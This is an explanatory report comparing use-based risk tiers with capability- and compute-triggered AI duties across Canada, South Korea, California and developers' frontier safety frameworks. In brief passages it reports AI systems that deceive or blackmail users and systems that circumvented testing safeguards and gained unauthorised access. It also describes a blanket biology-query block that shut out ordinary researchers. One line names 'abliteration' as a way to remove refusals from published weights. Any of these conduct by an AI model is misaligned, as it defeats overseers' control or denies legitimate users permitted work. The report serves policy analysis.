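# Capability Triggers and Use-Based Risk Tiers in Asia-Pacific and Canadian AI Rules

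## How a rule decides who owes what

AI regulation consists of the laws, official codes and guidelines that governments use to place duties on the companies that build and use artificial intelligence. Many AI systems do one job, such as scoring loan applications, and a rule can base a company's duties on that job. A general-purpose model is harder to classify by use because it can do many kinds of task and companies build it into many products. The same model may draft letters in one office and sort patients in another.

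Another worry is that the most capable of these models could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. These are usually called frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects competing definitions, including some that compare a model with its rivals, some that add a severe risk to public safety, and some that use the amount of computation that went into training. Under a comparative definition, an unchanged model can stop being a frontier model when more capable ones appear.

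A government can attach duties to an AI model based on what the model can do, or to an AI system based on what people use it for. It can also add no new duties and rely on existing law. South Korea, Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, China, India and Vietnam have not all made the same choice.

### The four parts of a rule

Any AI rule has to specify four things: the trigger (the fact that brings a duty into force), who bears the duty, what the duty is, and when it begins. The duty usually falls on the developer, which builds the model or system, or the deployer, which offers or uses it in a particular setting. A bank that buys a model to answer its customers is a deployer, while a company that sells a chatbot running on its own model is both a developer and a deployer.

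For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier models, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that also meet a revenue test. It places no duties on deployers. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets the revenue test at more than $500 million for the company and its affiliates together in the preceding calendar year, so a company knows in January whether it meets the test. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the central duty as writing and publishing a document that sets out the developer's risks, mitigations and security measures.

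The choice of trigger limits what the rest of the rule can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, describes a threshold as a comparison between a measured quantity and a set value. Different quantities become measurable at different times. A developer can estimate its computing needs before training starts, but it can test the model's capabilities only once the model exists and count its users only after release. A government that wants to control how developers handle their training data therefore cannot make the duty depend on a fact that emerges only once the model is in use.

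It also matters who does the measuring. The same report cites New York, where businesses decided for themselves whether an AI rule applied to them, and many showed no sign of complying.

### Use, capability and their stand-ins

A use-based risk tier sets duties according to where an AI system is used, such as in hiring or medicine. The duties are heavier where a mistake could hurt people more. In Canada's bill and South Korea's law, "high-impact" AI means systems used where they can seriously affect people. Deployers have many of the duties under such rules because they choose the setting.

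A capability-triggered obligation applies once a model can do a specified dangerous thing, whatever anyone uses it for. It needs a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the rule requires stronger safeguards. The developer, an outside auditor, or an AI safety institute (a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks) must then test the model against that threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that several developers have already adopted such thresholds for themselves.

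Tests of dangerous ability come late and experts dispute them, so lawmakers have looked for something easier to count. The most common substitute is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. As training compute has increased, models' errors have fallen fairly smoothly and predictably, while their practical abilities have also grown, but less predictably. The article therefore treats a compute threshold as a filter that leads to closer scrutiny, and warns against reading it as a precise measure of danger. South Korean law regulates some systems by their training compute, and these are usually called "high-performance AI" in English.

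Lawmakers can also look at the developer's size or spending. Frontier models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, so a company's revenue or research budget gives a rough idea of whether it could be making one.

### One model, three tasks

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model. An advertising agency uses it to write copy, and an employer uses it to screen job applicants. The model could also give real help to someone making a pathogen. The table shows what each trigger would typically produce.

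| Trigger | Duties for this model | Who bears them | When they begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Impact assessment and risk plan for the job screening; at most a label on the advertisements; nothing for the pathogen help | Mainly the employer, as deployer | After the model's release, when the employer puts it to work |
| Capability | Safeguards against pathogen misuse; nothing for advertisements or screening | The developer | Once tests reveal the ability, which can be before release |
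| Training compute | Reporting, testing or risk assessment for the whole model, if it exceeds the set figure | The developer | Before release; the developer can foresee it before training |
| Developer's size or spending | Disclosure and risk management across the company's activities | The developer | When its accounts or budget cross the line, whether or not a model is ready |

The advertisements are mostly the easy case. Whiteford's *AI Regulation is Moving from Models to Moments*, a law firm's note on a company that uses one approved model for several purposes, mentions possible labelling rules for synthetic video and audio. But it can be hard to tell whether a particular use falls within a use-based tier.

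In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI made a decision that materially affected someone's access to work, credit or other services. An algorithm that picks who sees a job advertisement arguably makes such a decision, and a model that helps write the job description conceivably does too. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example. The bill exempted small businesses as users, but the same reading would apply to a larger employer.

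Use-based tiers are meant for uses such as screening job applicants, which are hard for a capability rule to cover because a model needs only ordinary ability to rank résumés and do harm. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of fourteen language models as résumé screeners, with more than 24,000 paired job postings for each model. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no significant racial gap or one in favour of Black applicants, of up to 3.01 points. A capability threshold set at the level of weapons assistance would have missed these biases. A regulator also could not have inferred them from how advanced a model was, because the direction of the bias varied with the model's age, maker and size, so someone has to examine the screening itself.

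The pathogen case presents the opposite difficulty. No business deploys the model for that purpose, so there is no deployer to assess the impact and no tier for the use. A person attempting it will not file a risk plan. A government can ban the act, but the ban does not change the model before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that when a model might deceive or blackmail its users, the dangerous property comes from training and users have little means of detecting it.

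Anthropic has already reported a model of this kind. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The company judged that the model could "meaningfully help" a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

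Experiments with earlier models gave more mixed results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Among those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, but the difference was not significant. A later pooled analysis estimated the benefit at about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range that included no benefit.

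The effect was much larger on biology problems that people solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The laboratory trial used models more than a year older than Anthropic's, so it does not settle what current models can do. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a score on a computer-based test as proof of danger in a laboratory.

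A capability trigger puts the duty on the developer while it still controls who gets access. The resulting safeguards can heavily restrict legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched an earlier model, Fable 5, with almost all biology queries blocked, including those from ordinary researchers, because a skilled attacker can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

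### The developer as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that rules for frontier AI should focus on companies more than on particular models or uses. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on research and development of broadly capable AI, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Such a company would owe duties for its conduct as a whole, including how it trains, tests and guards its models.

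They argue in part that some dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than from its models. Rules about models would not cover a developer that lets a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or one that fails to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

They also distrust training compute as a stand-in for dangerous properties. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved on earlier models by reasoning before it answered, and it did better when it had more computation for that reasoning. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below 10²⁶ FLOP, yet it outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. A trigger based directly on dangerous properties would avoid this problem, but a developer could then escape regulation by not looking for them. That would be perverse while the public depends on developers' own tests.

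Companies change more slowly than models, and a legislator can follow a research budget more easily than a training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare American financial regulation, much of which applies to institutions, with drug approval, which applies to individual products. A drug does not usually become riskier after it ships, but a bank's internal failures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. They think frontier AI is more like banking. Regulating the company also avoids the question of when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company can report at regular intervals on whatever models it has.

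One objection is that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has tests for common control, and that a split would be easy to notice with only five to ten such firms in the country. They concede that if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, regulating large developers might not be enough, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. If a small company had built the model in the example, for instance, it would owe nothing for the pathogen help.

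*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had already made this point, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build influential and potentially risky models. It added that generic measures such as headcount would cover large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A trigger that counts only spending on advanced AI research largely avoids that second problem, but it doesn't solve the problem of small developers like DeepSeek. In comments on a draft of the report, the Institute for Law & AI agreed that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were for now preferable to thresholds based on the developer. SB 53 uses both kinds of threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that a mixed design could be a sensible intermediate step.

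The proposal is for the United States, where many of the largest developers have their headquarters. Most other governments could copy the trigger, but it would mainly place duties on foreign companies.

### Law, guidance and diplomacy

How binding and lasting a duty is depends on the kind of document that contains it. A statute is a law passed by the legislature, and courts or regulators can enforce it. A decree is a binding order from the executive that often fills in details a statute leaves open. South Korea's statute, for example, leaves its compute threshold to a decree. The executive can usually withdraw its own orders without the legislature. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first working compute threshold, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

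Voluntary guidance is government advice, or a code of conduct, that carries no penalty of its own. It can still affect a company's legal duties. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but as CSIS explains, it spells out how companies can meet duties that the EU's AI Act states only in broad terms. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* raises the possibility that an American court would find a legal duty of care in a company's public promises about security testing.

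Governments also endorse international texts that do not change their domestic law. In October 2023 the G7 leaders agreed the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. The code recommends paying particular attention to offensive cyber capabilities and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and it sets no compute threshold. Support from Canada and Japan, both G7 members, is evidence of what they think developers should do, but it does not show whether Canadian or Japanese law requires anything. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which twenty AI companies signed, are likewise not South Korean law.

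A single government can therefore take one approach in its statutes and decrees, another in its guidance, and a third in its diplomacy. Merging the three would credit Canada and Japan with capability rules that are not binding. Counting only statutes would leave out any government that deals with frontier models mainly through advice.

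## The case for duties that follow use

Software that ranks job applicants can keep someone from getting a job, while the same software sorting old invoices can do little damage to anyone. People who favour use-based risk tiers therefore argue that legal duties should depend on the setting in which software is used, because that is where the harm happens.

Canada developed use-based duties in a directive that binds federal departments and in the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the government introduced in Parliament in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. South Korea's law also has separate rules for high-impact AI, and in 2024 Australia proposed duties for high-risk settings.

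### Why look at the setting

The government gave its reasons in the *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, a March 2023 guide to the bill. It lists incidents that had already damaged public trust, including a large company's résumé screener that discriminated against women and facial recognition systems biased against women and people of colour. The guide accepts that a system's impact depends on both its capabilities and its context, but it defines nearly all its examples of systems that might need regulation by their use, such as deciding who gets credit or who sees a doctor first.

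One witness told the House of Commons industry committee that the bill dealt with "a system used in a high-impact context", and that "high-impact" did not describe the system itself, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Satellite navigation appears in the same testimony as an example of everyday AI that poses no significant risk and so should have no duties under the bill.

Regulators who specialise in a setting also know what can go wrong there. By 2023 Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, was revising its guidelines on financial model risk, and Health Canada had published principles for machine learning in medical devices. Human rights law, consumer protection law and the Criminal Code already applied to many uses of AI. The government still saw gaps in this coverage. A rejected job applicant can complain to a human rights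 commission but may never learn that biased software made the choice, and many sensitive uses have no sector regulator. AIDA was meant to fill those gaps without replacing the specialist regulators.

The third argument is that duties based on use can be proportionate to risk. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), the department responsible for AIDA, intended duties to grow with the risk, so that a low-risk use would need little work even within a regulated class. Safeguards on a model can be much less selective. For example, Anthropic's early block on almost all biology queries also shut out ordinary researchers.

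Supporters also expect a use-based rule to outlast changes in technology. Losing a benefit affects a claimant in the same way whether a neural network or a short list of written rules produced the decision. AIDA's original definition of an AI system departed from this principle by naming techniques such as genetic algorithms and neural networks. The proposed amendments instead covered any system that uses a model to make inferences (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023, *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*).

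The argument that use-based duties are durable is good for new techniques but weaker for new uses. A list of settings needs no update when developers find a better way to screen résumés, but it needs one when a model makes possible a use that nobody had thought to list.

### How a federal department scores a system

Canada has applied a use-based rule to its own administration for years. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)* (2019) took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration, issued it. The directive binds departments, but it is not a statute and puts no direct duties on private developers. The Board can respond to a breach with any measure the Financial Administration Act allows.

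The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to systems that make or support an administrative decision, whatever technology they use. An administrative decision is one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive therefore covers a simple scoring formula that helps an official rule on a benefit claim, but not a frontier model that only tidies up internal memos. It also excludes systems in a test environment.

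Before a system goes into use, the senior official in charge of the programme must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which is a scored questionnaire, and publish the results. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps a department takes to reduce it.

The risk answers are worth up to 169 points. Questions about the data account for up to 55, and questions about the impact on people, such as whether they could reverse the decision, account for up to 52. The rest come from the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The mitigation answers are worth up to 77 points, for measures such as consultation, audit trails and a way to appeal. The tool takes 15% off the risk score only if a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points.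 The final score, as a percentage, determines which of four impact levels applies.

The table lists the main requirements of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as revised in 2023.

| Level | Score | Likely effect of the decision | Outside review | Who may decide | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | The system alone | None |
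| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | The system alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person must make the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | A person must make the final decision | The Treasury Board |

A department can avoid the expert review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. In a later guide to peer review, the Government of Canada (2025) kept the minimum of one expert for Levels II and III. Other duties also increase with the level. At Level I, a department only has to publish a general explanation of common results, whereas at Level IV it must explain each refusal of a benefit or service to the person concerned. Staff need no training at Level I but must take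 recurring courses at Level IV.

The 15% deduction can change whether a person must make the decision. A project with 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, is in Level III. With 62 or more mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which moves it to Level II, where the system may decide without a person. The safeguards that earn the deduction may well be good, but a department that adopts enough of them can remove the human decision-maker.

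The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describe an employment insurance system that helps manage the workload by putting active claims first. Officers do the recalculation if a client asks about a file, and a separate branch reviews contentious issues. The assessment gave the system 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, so the final score stayed at 30, about 18% of the current maximum. That put the system in Level I, with no peer review and no notice to claimants.

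Capability has a small role in the score. The form includes questions about what the system can do, and the employment insurance assessment lists a category that covers sorting and triaging large sets of data. But the questions about the system and its algorithm account for at most 32 of the 169 points, or 19%. A department could give the worst possible answer to every one of them and still be in Level I if nothing else about the project raised concern. The score depends mostly on the data and on how the decision affects people, which is what a use-based tier should measure.

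The scoring also has weak points. Departments assess themselves, and their instructions are to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This lowers the score when the question is about risk. Outsiders can object once the assessment is published, and departments must repeat it before launch and when the system changes. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the Treasury Board team calls the tool a work in progress.

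AIGS Canada, an AI governance and safety group, made a different complaint. *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) finds critical gaps in how federal institutions oversee advanced AI. The group wants continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, modelled on practice in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. These proposals would shift some of the government's attention from the decision to the system behind it.

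### From a blank definition to seven classes

AIDA would have extended use-based duties to private companies. It was part of Bill C-27, the *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, which also contained a new privacy law and a tribunal to enforce it. The bill had its first reading on 16 June 2022, according to the Parliament of Canada's record.

AIDA's main duties applied to high-impact systems. Whoever was responsible for an AI system had to assess whether it was high-impact. If it was, they had to identify and reduce the risks of harm or biased output and monitor whether the measures worked. But the bill defined high-impact systems only as those that met criteria in regulations, which the government had not yet written. According to openparliament.ca, one member of Parliament called this a tautology and asked when anyone would know what the bill meant.

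The rules would take effect at least two years after the bill passed. The companion document set aside six months for consultation, twelve for drafting, three for consultation on the draft and three more before the rules took effect. It named the factors the government would consider, including the severity of possible harm, the scale of use, whether people could realistically opt out and whether another law already dealt with the risk. The government said the delay would help it make the rules precise, keep them compatible with the European Union's and keep up with the technology. Meanwhile, companies could not tell whether they would have any duties under the rules.

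The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, gave way on this point in a letter to the committee on 28 November 2023. He proposed listing uses in the act itself. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall within one of seven classes.

| Class | Use | Main reason in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employment | Decisions on recruitment, referral, hiring, pay, promotion, training, apprenticeship, transfer or termination | Systems can repeat past discrimination |
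| 2. Services | Decisions on whether a person gets a service, its type or cost, or who gets priority | Hidden discrimination, such as refusing service by neighbourhood |
| 3. Biometrics | Processing biometric information to identify a person, except to confirm identity with consent, or to assess behaviour or state of mind | Privacy, bias and psychological harm |
| 4. Online content | Moderating content on online communications platforms, including search engines and social media, or deciding its prominence | Influence on expression and on what people see |
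| 5. Health and emergencies | Health care and emergency services, except uses that count as medical devices for humans | Health, safety and discrimination |
| 6. Courts and tribunals | Use by a court or administrative body in a decision about an individual who is a party to the case | Coercive power over people and effects on the rule of law |
| 7. Law enforcement | Helping a peace officer, such as a police officer, to carry out law enforcement powers and duties | Effects on human rights |

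The list was meant to fit around existing sector regulators. It excluded medical devices, for example, because Health Canada already assessed them before sale and monitored them afterwards. AIDA would still cover a system that sorts patients in an emergency ward, if it was not a medical device. The seven classes do not include self-driving vehicles, which the companion document had given as an example of a system critical to safety.

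Companies would have a list of classes from the first day, and the cabinet could add, change or remove a class by regulation, without a new act. In doing so, it would have to consider how severe and widespread the harm might be, the circumstances of the people who might be harmed, and whether another law already regulated the use.

The amendments also divided duties between companies. Anyone supplying a machine learning model for a high-impact system would have to take measures on its training data and on bias, and prepare a model card describing it. The company that first put the complete system on the market would have to assess its intended and foreseeable uses, test its safeguards and write a manual. The company running the system would have to keep people in charge of it, publish a plain description of it and, if it caused serious harm, stop operating it until better safeguards were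 in place.

A list of classes can still be crude. A witness quoted on openparliament.ca pointed out that health care includes appointment scheduling as well as diagnosis and treatment, and that the two have very different effects. Malpractice law, by comparison, is concerned with how much harm an act could do in its context. The minister's letter partly addressed this, since duties within a class would depend on the risk. But the details were again left for regulations, so the maker of a scheduling tool would know that the tool was in Class 5 without knowing what compliance would cost.

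### Models with no fixed use

The main objection to a list of uses is that a general-purpose model has no fixed place on it. Suppose a company sells a general chatbot and blocks customers from using it for hiring or any other listed purpose. In the letter, the minister expected many companies to do something like this. The chatbot would fall outside all seven classes, even if it could help someone make a pathogen, because no class covered weapons or cyberattacks.

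The bill as first introduced also did not cover such models at an earlier stage. The companion document describes a university researcher who publishes a model, a Firm A that trains it further and sells it as part of a high-impact system, and a Firm B that runs the system. Both firms have duties, but the researcher has none because publishing the model is not a commercial activity and a model alone is not a complete AI system. Exempting the researcher makes sense if the harm arises from Firm B's use, but is much less convincing if the model is already dangerous when the researcher publishes it.

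The government had partly recognised the problem in its companion document, which says that end users have little influence over how a general-purpose system works, so developers would need to deal with bias and harmful content. By October 2023 the minister had gone further. Mondaq's *Minister of Innovation Science and Industry of Canada Releases Proposed Amendments* reports an earlier letter in which the minister noted that the law could treat systems such as ChatGPT as high-impact, but that stakeholders thought these systems needed their own rules.

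The November amendments supplied those rules. They defined a general-purpose system as one designed for use, or for adaptation, in many fields and for many purposes, including some not considered during development. The first duties applied before a company initially made such a system available in international or interprovincial trade. A system's broad design and its entry into the market therefore triggered these duties together. The amendments set no threshold for training compute, dangerous abilities, number of users or company size.

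Before release, the company would have to:

- take measures on the data used in development;
- assess the possible adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use;
- set up measures against harm and biased output, and test whether they worked;
- build in features for human oversight;
- describe the system's capabilities, limitations and risks in plain language;
- have a qualified third party assess its compliance.

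If the system produced text, images, audio or video, the company would also have to make its best efforts to let the public recognise the output as AI-generated. The operator would then have to keep looking for risks, because users would find purposes the developer had not expected. If the system caused serious harm, the operator would have to stop it, fix the safeguards and report to a new AI and Data Commissioner.

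Capability would have mattered in several ways once these duties applied. A company can't foresee a model's uses without some idea of its abilities, and systems that generate content would have carried more duties than those that don't. If a change to a system created different risks, the updated system would have counted as new under the act, and the duties before release would have applied again. The cabinet could also have written different regulations for different categories of AI system, including stricter rules for the most capable models. But capability itself would not have triggered any duty, so a modest chatbot and a frontier model would both have fallen under the same section of the act.

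For the model that could help someone make a pathogen, this was still an improvement on the list of uses. If misuse was reasonably foreseeable, the developer would have had to assess it and put safeguards in place before release, even if nobody deployed the model in a listed setting. The amendments would also have let the minister halt a general-purpose system whose use created a risk of imminent and serious harm. Separately, AIDA would have made it a crime to release any AI system while knowing, or being reckless about whether, it was likely to cause serious harm, if that harm then occurred.

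Some dangers would have remained outside the rules. The duties began when a system reached the market, and the letter confirmed that companies would not have to show compliance during research and development. A developer could have trained a dangerous model and used it internally for months without having any duties under these sections. A company that released only a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, might have argued that it had released a model and not a "system". The separate duties for models applied only to models supplied for high-impact systems. They covered data, bias and documentation but not misuse, although regulations could have added to them.

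The wording of the new duties also did not match the reasons given for them. The letter justified them partly by risks to society, such as the effect of disinformation on democratic institutions. AIDA, as Austin and colleagues reproduce it, defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. Companies would have had to assess the broader category of "adverse impacts", but their duty to reduce risks covered only harm and biased output.

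### The critics and the end of the bill

Industry complained mostly about scope and responsibility. Developers feared that the law would hold them responsible for what happened after they handed over a system, and the minister responded with the separate duties for each company in the chain. Business representatives then objected that the word "services" in Class 2 of the new list was far too broad. This is a fair point, since pricing almost anything for an individual customer could fall within it. They also wanted more time to comment on amendments that had changed much of the act.

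Other critics questioned who would enforce the bill. The original version gave most of the powers to the minister, whose department also promotes Canada's AI industry. The amendments gave investigations and audits to the Commissioner, but the Commissioner would remain inside the department. The minister would also keep the power to order a company to fix or stop a system.

AIDA also exempted government institutions and products under the control of the defence minister and the intelligence agencies. The minister told those who wanted the state's own AI regulated that the Treasury Board directive already covered federal decisions, and that AIDA would apply to commercial systems sold to police, courts and hospitals. The government would therefore be bound by a policy it could rewrite itself rather than by the statute that companies would face.

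Civil liberties groups had concerns about fundamental rights, according to the title of a Law360 article on the Canadian Parliament's reading list for Bill C-27. In April 2024, a group of critics described the committee's study as hasty and confusing and called on the minister to send AIDA back for further work. The committee had by then spent months on the bill, but it held its first two months of hearings without the full text of the AIDA amendments.

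The committee held 34 meetings on Bill C-27 between 26 September 2023 and 26 September 2024 but never sent it back to the House. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, so the seven classes and the duties for general-purpose systems never became law. Of the two texts, only the directive is in force, and its use-based duties apply to federal departments, not to the companies that develop frontier models.

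## The case for duties that follow capability

Supporters of capability-triggered obligations argue that a list of uses misses some dangerous models, such as one that could help someone make a pathogen. They say such models are dangerous before anyone puts them to a particular use, so a developer's duties should begin as soon as the dangerous ability exists.

### Danger before deployment

The dangers they usually cite are help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) called loss of control a more speculative concern than the other two. By September 2026, leaders from about twenty countries had raised that concern in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement on the website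 of the President of the Republic of Finland. They wrote that capable systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

A system could escape during testing, or a thief could copy its weights, before anyone releases or deploys it. Duties that begin when a business starts using the system would come too late in these cases. So would duties that begin when the product reaches the market, as those in Canada's rules for general-purpose systems would have.

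The second argument is that only the developer can do much about these dangers. Koessler and colleagues trace much of the risk to a few decisions inside frontier companies, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Before release, the developer can test the model, train it to refuse some requests, restrict access or hold it back. An employer that uses the same model to screen job applicants can audit its own hiring, but it can't remove information about viruses from the model.

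If the developer publishes the weights, it loses most of this control too. People can then remove the safeguards from their own copies. One method is "abliteration", which disables the part of a model's internal processing that makes it refuse requests.

A capability threshold also limits the burden on makers of weaker models. The maker of a modest chatbot would have no duties beyond showing that the model was weak, whereas Canada's amendments did not distinguish between weaker and stronger models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, says in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a threshold based only on training compute could miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only benign ones.

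A developer also needs to know in advance which abilities will require safeguards against biological, chemical and advanced cyber threats, because those safeguards can take a lot of time and money to build. If it waits until a model is ready to decide what counts as too dangerous, the decision will fall to people who have just spent a great deal on the model and want to sell it.

Another attraction of conditional duties was that people could accept them without agreeing about how AI would develop. Someone who doubted that AI would ever help with weapons could support a rule that imposed no burden unless it did. This argument is somewhat weaker now that Anthropic has reported a model with such an ability, because the condition is no longer hypothetical and the safeguards impose a real burden.

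### An if-then commitment, step by step

Developers have worked out most of the detail of capability triggers themselves. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a capability threshold, named safeguards will be in place or work will stop. A developer usually makes such promises in a frontier safety framework, a published document that sets out its thresholds, tests and safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research organisation where Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper.

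OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it covers. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The High threshold for biology and chemistry illustrates how a commitment works.

The developer begins with a threat scenario describing who might cause harm and how the model would help them. In this case, a person with basic scientific training but no specialist experience wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. A lack of skill currently stops most such people, so the developer looks for signs that the model could supply it. A model that can explain why an experiment failed might do so, while one that only lists dangerous viruses offers little more than a textbook does.

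OpenAI's April 2025 thresholds are based on what a model could help someone do. A model is rated High if it could give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat, beyond what the novice could manage without it. It is rated Critical if it has much greater abilities, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

Next the developer must test whether the model has reached the threshold. It can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so it uses substitutes, including written questions, attempts by experts to extract dangerous help, and trials that compare novices with and without the model. These substitutes can produce very different results, as the laboratory and computer-based trials of novices did, and researchers disagree about how well any of them measures the danger.

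Because of this uncertainty, a careful developer acts before its tests show that the model has crossed the threshold. The tests may have missed an ability, or users may make the model more capable by connecting it to better tools. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. OpenAI similarly announced stronger safeguards, more testing and extra security in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology. It says it is applying the same principle to the cyber abilities of its newer model, Astra. However, "sufficiently far away" is a judgement, and an outsider could not easily tell whether a company had met that condition.

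Next, the safeguards for this threshold need to deal with at least two kinds of people, customers who misuse the model and thieves who steal its weights. Filters on questions and answers, along with bans on suspicious accounts, can stop the customers. They do nothing against a thief who runs the model elsewhere, so the developer also needs strong security around the weights.

The last step is deciding whether to proceed or stop. OpenAI's framework bars the company from deploying a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model rated Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI, recommends what level and type of safeguards to require.

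If tests put a new model at High, OpenAI could release it with strong filters, offer it only to vetted laboratories, or hold it back while engineers improve the safeguards. The threshold leaves that choice to OpenAI but prevents it from releasing the model as it would a less capable one, provided that the company keeps its promise.

### What the developers have changed

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its framework, from December 2023, a "living document", and has since tightened it in some places and loosened it in others. The clearest loosening concerns persuasion. The first version had a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The April 2025 version dropped the category because, in OpenAI's view, persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework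 2.0*, found this reasoning entirely unconvincing. OpenAI's argument that persuasion needs a response from society as a whole is reasonable, but it is not a reason for the company to stop measuring how well its models can persuade.

*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that the same revision allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another laboratory releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would acknowledge the change publicly. The clause has some logic, since one company's restraint achieves less when the same help is available elsewhere, but it also lets the least careful developer influence what the others do.

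However, the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave more detail about the safeguards a model rated High would need, grouping them into protection against misuse, protection against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the misuse measures "fine directions" but finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. It also objects that the High threshold for cyberattacks requires a model to automate them, when a model might make human attackers far more effective well before that point.

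Anthropic has changed its approach more fundamentally. Its first policy set out the safeguards that each level of capability would require. The May 2025 version kept a similar structure. Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the stronger safeguards in place and checking that the model did not need still stronger ones.

Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February 2026, saying that it had learned about the old one's benefits and shortcomings. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, opens with the industry-wide recommendations and has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. It also provides for a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review of those reports. Anthropic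 thus weakened its promise to hold back a model unilaterally while accepting stricter duties to explain itself.

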